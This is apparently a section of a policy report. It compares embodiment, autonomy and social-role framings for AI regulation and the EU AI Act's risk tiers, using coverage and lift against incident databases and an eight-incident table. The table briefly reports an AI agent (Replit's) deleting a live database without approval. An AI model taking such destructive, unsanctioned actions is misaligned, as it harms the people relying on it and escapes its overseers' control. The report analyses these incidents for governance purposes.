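The best predictors are the hardest for a regulator to observe. A regulator can check a product's advertising and require the company to report how long conversations last. Age is the only vulnerability a company can check at sign-up, and even that check is unreliable if users just type in a date of birth. Suicidal thoughts appear only in private messages, which the company's software can scan but a regulator normally can't read.

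Scanning also produces many false alarms. Suppose 0.15 percent of 800 million weekly users are planning suicide, and the software flags 90 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1.1 million people correctly and 8 million wrongly, so only about one in eight flagged users would be planning suicide. That is accurate enough for showing someone a crisis line, but a poor basis for calling the police or locking an account.

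The role a system occupies is easier to measure across a whole product than for one person. In a companion study to the MIT trial, Phang and colleagues (2025) used software to look for emotional signs in millions of ChatGPT conversations without any human reading them, and found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. A regulator could ask for the same figures every quarter, broken down by age. The maker of the girl's maths tutor would then have to report that a growing share of its pupils' conversations were no longer about maths, though the figures wouldn't identify her.

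## Which framing best matches the harms on record?

So far, this report has compared each framing with a different set of records, using robot injuries for embodiment, crashes and agent failures for autonomy, and chatbot cases for social role. A fair comparison requires applying the same tests to all three, and this section uses coverage and lift. Coverage is the share of recorded harms that come from systems a framing flags for stricter duties. Lift is the harm rate among flagged systems divided by the rate among all systems, so a lift of 1 means the flag is no better than picking systems at random.

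Suppose a country has 1,000 AI systems, and 100 of them hurt somebody in a year. The overall rate is then 10 percent. Three invented rules could do very differently:

| Rule | Systems flagged | Harmful systems among them | Coverage | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any system the public can use | 900 | 95 | 95% | 1.06 |
| Robots that lift patients | 10 | 8 | 8% | 8 |
| A mixed list of risky uses | 200 | 60 | 60% | 3 |

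The first rule covers nearly all the harm, but the systems it flags are barely more dangerous than average. The second flags very dangerous machines but misses 92 percent of the harm.

Lift also equals coverage divided by the share of systems the rule flags (0.60 ÷ 0.20 = 3 for the mixed list). An incident database can supply the coverage but not the share of systems flagged, because it has no entries for systems that worked.

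Coverage also depends on how broad the categories are. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared AI incidents with the risks that companies had disclosed to American investors. When they sorted risks into 24 types, the companies had never disclosed the relevant type for 50 percent of 1,901 incidents. The figure for the same disclosures fell to 42 percent with seven broader categories, and to 26 percent if a warning about any AI harm counted.

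Coverage also varied widely by kind of harm. The filings covered 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2 percent of harms to society as a whole. They did not cover, for example, a 2024 change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent.

### How many incidents fall in the EU's strict tiers?

The MIT AI Risk Initiative runs a tracker that sorts reports from the AI Incident Database by the tiers of the EU AI Act. The tracker puts about 5 percent of incidents in the prohibited tier and 26 percent in the high-risk tier, so most incidents fall outside these two strict tiers.

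The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview* describes an earlier version of the tracker, which gave 3 percent and 35 percent. New incidents may explain some of the change. In that version, malicious actors accounted for 35 percent of all incidents but 57 percent of those from 2025, and the high-risk list includes few of the tools that fraudsters use. The sorting may also have changed, because a language model does it and the project has been revising the model's instructions.

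The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small test of that sorting. Two people with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents from reports. Their agreement on the EU tier was 0.56, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. They then settled on a joint answer for each incident. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and four of them agreed with the joint answers less than chance would predict.

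Clearer instructions brought the best model up to the human level, but the researchers wrote and tested those instructions on the same ten incidents. Of the models' mistakes, 43 percent placed an incident too high and 57 percent placed it too low. The 31 percent figure is therefore rough but has no obvious bias.

*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger dataset, with about 265,000 news reports grouped into 54,386 incidents. Experts checked the EU tier of 2,285 incidents, and the researchers trained a model on most of these and tested it on the rest. The model chose the right tier 54 percent of the time, and the researchers then used it to label every incident. The dataset's size reduces random noise, but it doesn't correct any mistakes the model makes consistently.

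Language models classify written scenarios more accurately than news stories about accidents. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a system that classified such scenarios scored 0.87 for prohibited uses and 0.85 for high-risk ones, on a measure where 1 is perfect. News stories are probably harder partly because the risk tier depends heavily on the purpose the provider specified, which a story may never mention.

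### Do high-risk systems cause more than their share?

To calculate the lift of the high-risk tier, we would need to know what share of all AI in use belongs to it. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a survey of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, provides the nearest figure. The institute collected descriptions of 2,451 AI uses from the websites and product materials of 628 firms. It assigned each use to a tier by combining the classifications of five language models, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 firms the reviewers could classify, 142 (25.4 percent) had at least one high-risk use, and none had a prohibited one.

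The tracker's 26 percent can't be compared directly with this 25.4 percent, because the survey counts each firm by its riskiest use and the average firm had about four uses. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a lift of 1.02, which would mean that high-risk systems cause no more harm than others. If each of the 142 firms had only one high-risk use, about 6.5 percent of all the uses would be high-risk, and the same division would give a lift of 4.

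Even if the survey counted uses, it would cover a different population from the tracker. The tracker's incidents come from many countries, and many involve products from very large companies. The survey covers small German firms and counts each one equally, regardless of how many customers it has. The two projects also classified their cases differently. In the survey, five models first labelled 197 firms, or 35 percent, high-risk, and reviewers cut that to 142. Nobody has checked every incident in the tracker this way.

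The survey makes a similar mistake when it concludes that the high-risk share far exceeds the European Commission's 2021 estimate of 5 to 15 percent. The Commission estimated a share of AI applications, while the survey reports a share of firms.

The true lift matters because complying with the label is expensive. According to a 2021 study that the survey cites, a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year on compliance for one product. If the lift were close to 1, firms would be spending a lot to meet duties that fell on the wrong systems.

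Harm rates are better measured against use than against the number of firms. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when Americans asked for support. Conversations with these failures rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the total number of conversations in which Americans sought this support rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the failure rate fell from 60 percent to about 33 percent. Over the same period, matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from two to twelve.

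These estimates apply OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and Mengesha and colleagues give only a 59 percent probability that use rose while the rate fell. If the estimates are right, recorded incidents multiplied while the risk per conversation nearly halved.

### The European Commission's review of its lists

The EU's legislators set the tiers through what Gasiola and colleagues call an abstract assessment of risk. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the first yearly review of the prohibited and high-risk lists, drew on the views of member states, a public consultation with 547 responses, and 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025 in the OECD's monitor.

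Almost half of the cases fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws, such as those on data protection and copyright. About 10 percent involved regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving vehicles. Some others were hypothetical or involved unlabeled deepfakes.

The Commission looked more closely at the remaining 30 percent or so, about two-thirds of them as possible prohibited practices and the rest as possible high-risk uses. Many were not clearly on either list, and even if all of them had been on one, the strict tiers would have covered only about 40 percent of the incidents. The Commission did not give precise proportions because the monitor's summaries were often too short to classify reliably.

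The clearest gap concerned software that makes nude images of real people. The Act banned systems that harmfully manipulate or exploit people, but this software doesn't manipulate the person pictured. The EU has since banned it specifically. Political disinformation belonged to one of the high-risk areas but didn't clearly match any listed use. Most self-help chatbots didn't match any listed use either, and the Commission decided to keep monitoring them.

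Otherwise the Commission saw no immediate need for changes, but its evidence for this is weak. Member states mostly said it was too early to judge. In the consultation, the Commission counted people who left the question blank as satisfied with the lists. The incidents also all date from before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI.

The Commission found no incidents involving AI systems for independent learning and treated this as one reason not to list them. The lack of recorded incidents is weak evidence of safety because incident databases record slow harms poorly.

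### Eight incidents side by side

The next table applies all three framings and the EU tiers to the same incidents. A system gets a "yes" for body if it has a moving body, for autonomy if it chose and carried out the harmful action with nobody approving or supervising it, and for role if it held a position of care or authority over the person it harmed. "Partly" means the answer depends on how someone defines the feature. The last column gives the likely result under EU law as it stands in December 2026, wherever the incident happened.

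| Incident | Body | Autonomy | Role | Strict EU tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm kills a worker after a sensor adjustment, 2018 | Yes | Partly: fixed programme | No | No: probably not AI |
| Uber test car kills a pedestrian, 2018 | Yes | Partly: inattentive safety driver | No | Yes: high-risk, through vehicle law |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database, 2025 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Adam Raine dies after confiding in ChatGPT, 2025 (cause disputed) | No | No | Partly: occupied role only | No: disclosure only |
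| Software wrongly flags people on housing benefit for fraud | No | Partly: officials investigate | Yes | Yes: high-risk |
| Google's search changes cut traffic to Turkish news outlets, 2024 | No | Yes | Partly: controls who finds them | No |
| Fraudsters fake a video call with a firm's managers, 2024 | No | No | No | Partly: banned only under certain conditions |
| Pupils in Spain make fake nude images of classmates | No | No | No | Yes: now banned |

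If only a clear "yes" counts, body and autonomy each cover two of the eight incidents, role covers one and the EU tiers cover three. If "partly" also counts, autonomy rises to five, role to three and the EU tiers to four, while body stays at two because it has no borderline cases. The result for autonomy therefore depends mostly on whether a system counts as autonomous when its driver is distracted or when it follows a fixed programme.

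The table can't be used to estimate coverage, because its incidents were chosen for variety. Adding eight deaths from the American records of robot fatalities would raise the body framing's coverage from 25 percent to 63 percent. The table also contains no harmless systems, so it can't be used to measure lift.

### Why deliberate misuse escapes all three framings

The video call and the nude images are the only incidents in the table that none of the three framings covers. In the first, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup paid about $25 million after a call in which the other participants were deepfakes.

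When a fraudster uses AI-generated video to pose as a senior manager on a call, the software has no body, produces video on request, and serves its user as a tool. It has no role in the victim's life. The fraudster claims one, but a rule about the software's role wouldn't cover that.

Cases like these are too common to treat as exceptions. The MIT tracker labels about half of all incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses a June 2026 copy of the tracker's data, which lists 567 of 1,498 incidents (38 percent) under malicious actors. The share of intentional incidents is higher, presumably because a company can also cause harm deliberately, for example by spying on its staff.

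If half of the incidents are deliberate and a framing covers none of those, it can cover at most 50 percent of all incidents, however well it predicts accidents. The real maximum is probably a little higher, because some deliberate harm involves a feature the framing flags, as when someone hijacks a humanoid robot or builds a chatbot for romance scams.

Coverage also gives a $25 million fraud the same weight as a fake advertisement that fooled nobody. Giudici and colleagues report that only 10 of the 1,498 incidents had the highest rating for direct financial harm, while 1,166 were rated 1 on a scale from 0 to 5. A rule that covered only those ten would apply to less than 1 percent of incidents but might prevent a large part of the losses.

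Lift is even harder to measure for misuse than for accidents. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't tell whether cyberattacks and deepfake scams were becoming more harmful per attempt, because attackers don't report how often they try and failed attempts rarely become public.

### One framing, several, or the use and the people exposed?

A single framing makes sense for a law with a single aim. If the aim is to stop machines from crushing people, a rule based on embodiment covers every case by definition, but it misses all the cases of deleted databases. No framing can therefore be best for all harms.

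A combined rule could flag any system with a body, high autonomy or an intimate role. It would cover five or six of the eight incidents in the table but also flag many more harmless systems. Among the 1,000 invented systems, suppose that 100 have bodies and 25 of those are harmful, which gives a lift of 2.5. If the combined rule flags 400 systems and 65 are harmful, coverage rises from 25 to 65 percent, but lift falls to 1.6. Having each feature trigger only the duty that suits it would avoid some unnecessary duties. For example, a factory arm would need a force limit but no protocol for suicidal users.

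Classifying systems by their use and by the people exposed to them can distinguish products that look identical. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of shift-planning software, which may be low-risk if it uses the expected number of customers but can easily become high-risk if it uses the characteristics of individual employees. This approach can also protect people who never use the system, such as the Spanish schoolgirls, and it is the only one of the three that covers most deliberate misuse.

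Basing obligations on use and exposed people has two weaknesses. First, someone has to list the harmful use, and the EU's lists, which already work largely this way, cover only about a third of the tracked incidents. Second, the use can be hard to establish. The appliedAI Institute's reviewers could not classify 69 of the 628 start-ups, often because the answer depended on where a customer would install the product. Use and exposed people still look like the best basis on coverage, provided that legislators keep the lists up to date, but nobody has the data to tell whether they are also the best basis on lift.

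### The case for rules that an inspector can check

A rule prevents harm only if firms follow it, and vague rules are harder to follow. For example, a carefully drafted rule that covers 60 percent of harms would reach only 30 percent if firms applied it correctly half the time. A cruder rule that covers 40 percent would reach 36 percent if firms applied it correctly 90 percent of the time. In MIT's test, two reviewers with the same reports and instructions agreed only moderately about the EU tiers, and a company with money at stake has less reason to agree with its regulator.

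Rules that outsiders can check also matter because companies reveal few failures themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies' filings disclosed fewer than 2 percent of the matched incidents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, studied 480 incidents, excluding misuse and misinformation, and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5 percent). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits. The true share detected internally is probably higher, since a company that catches a fault early may fix it without telling anyone.

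Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 88 percent of the internally detected incidents at least partly met the EU's monitoring duty, compared with 5 percent of the others. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because their test for monitoring included how the incident came to light. The EU duty doesn't apply yet, so the companies weren't breaking it.

Simple rules have a drawback too, because firms can design around them. A company could escape a rule about autonomy by adding an approval button that its staff press without reading. Hiding a robot's arm would be much harder, which gives rules based on embodiment an advantage that neither coverage nor lift measures.

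A rule can be easy to check even if it doesn't depend on a physical feature. The EU's ban on software that makes sexual images of real people without their consent depends on what the software does and to whom. An inspector can test an app for that in a few minutes, without deciding how autonomous it is or what social role it plays.
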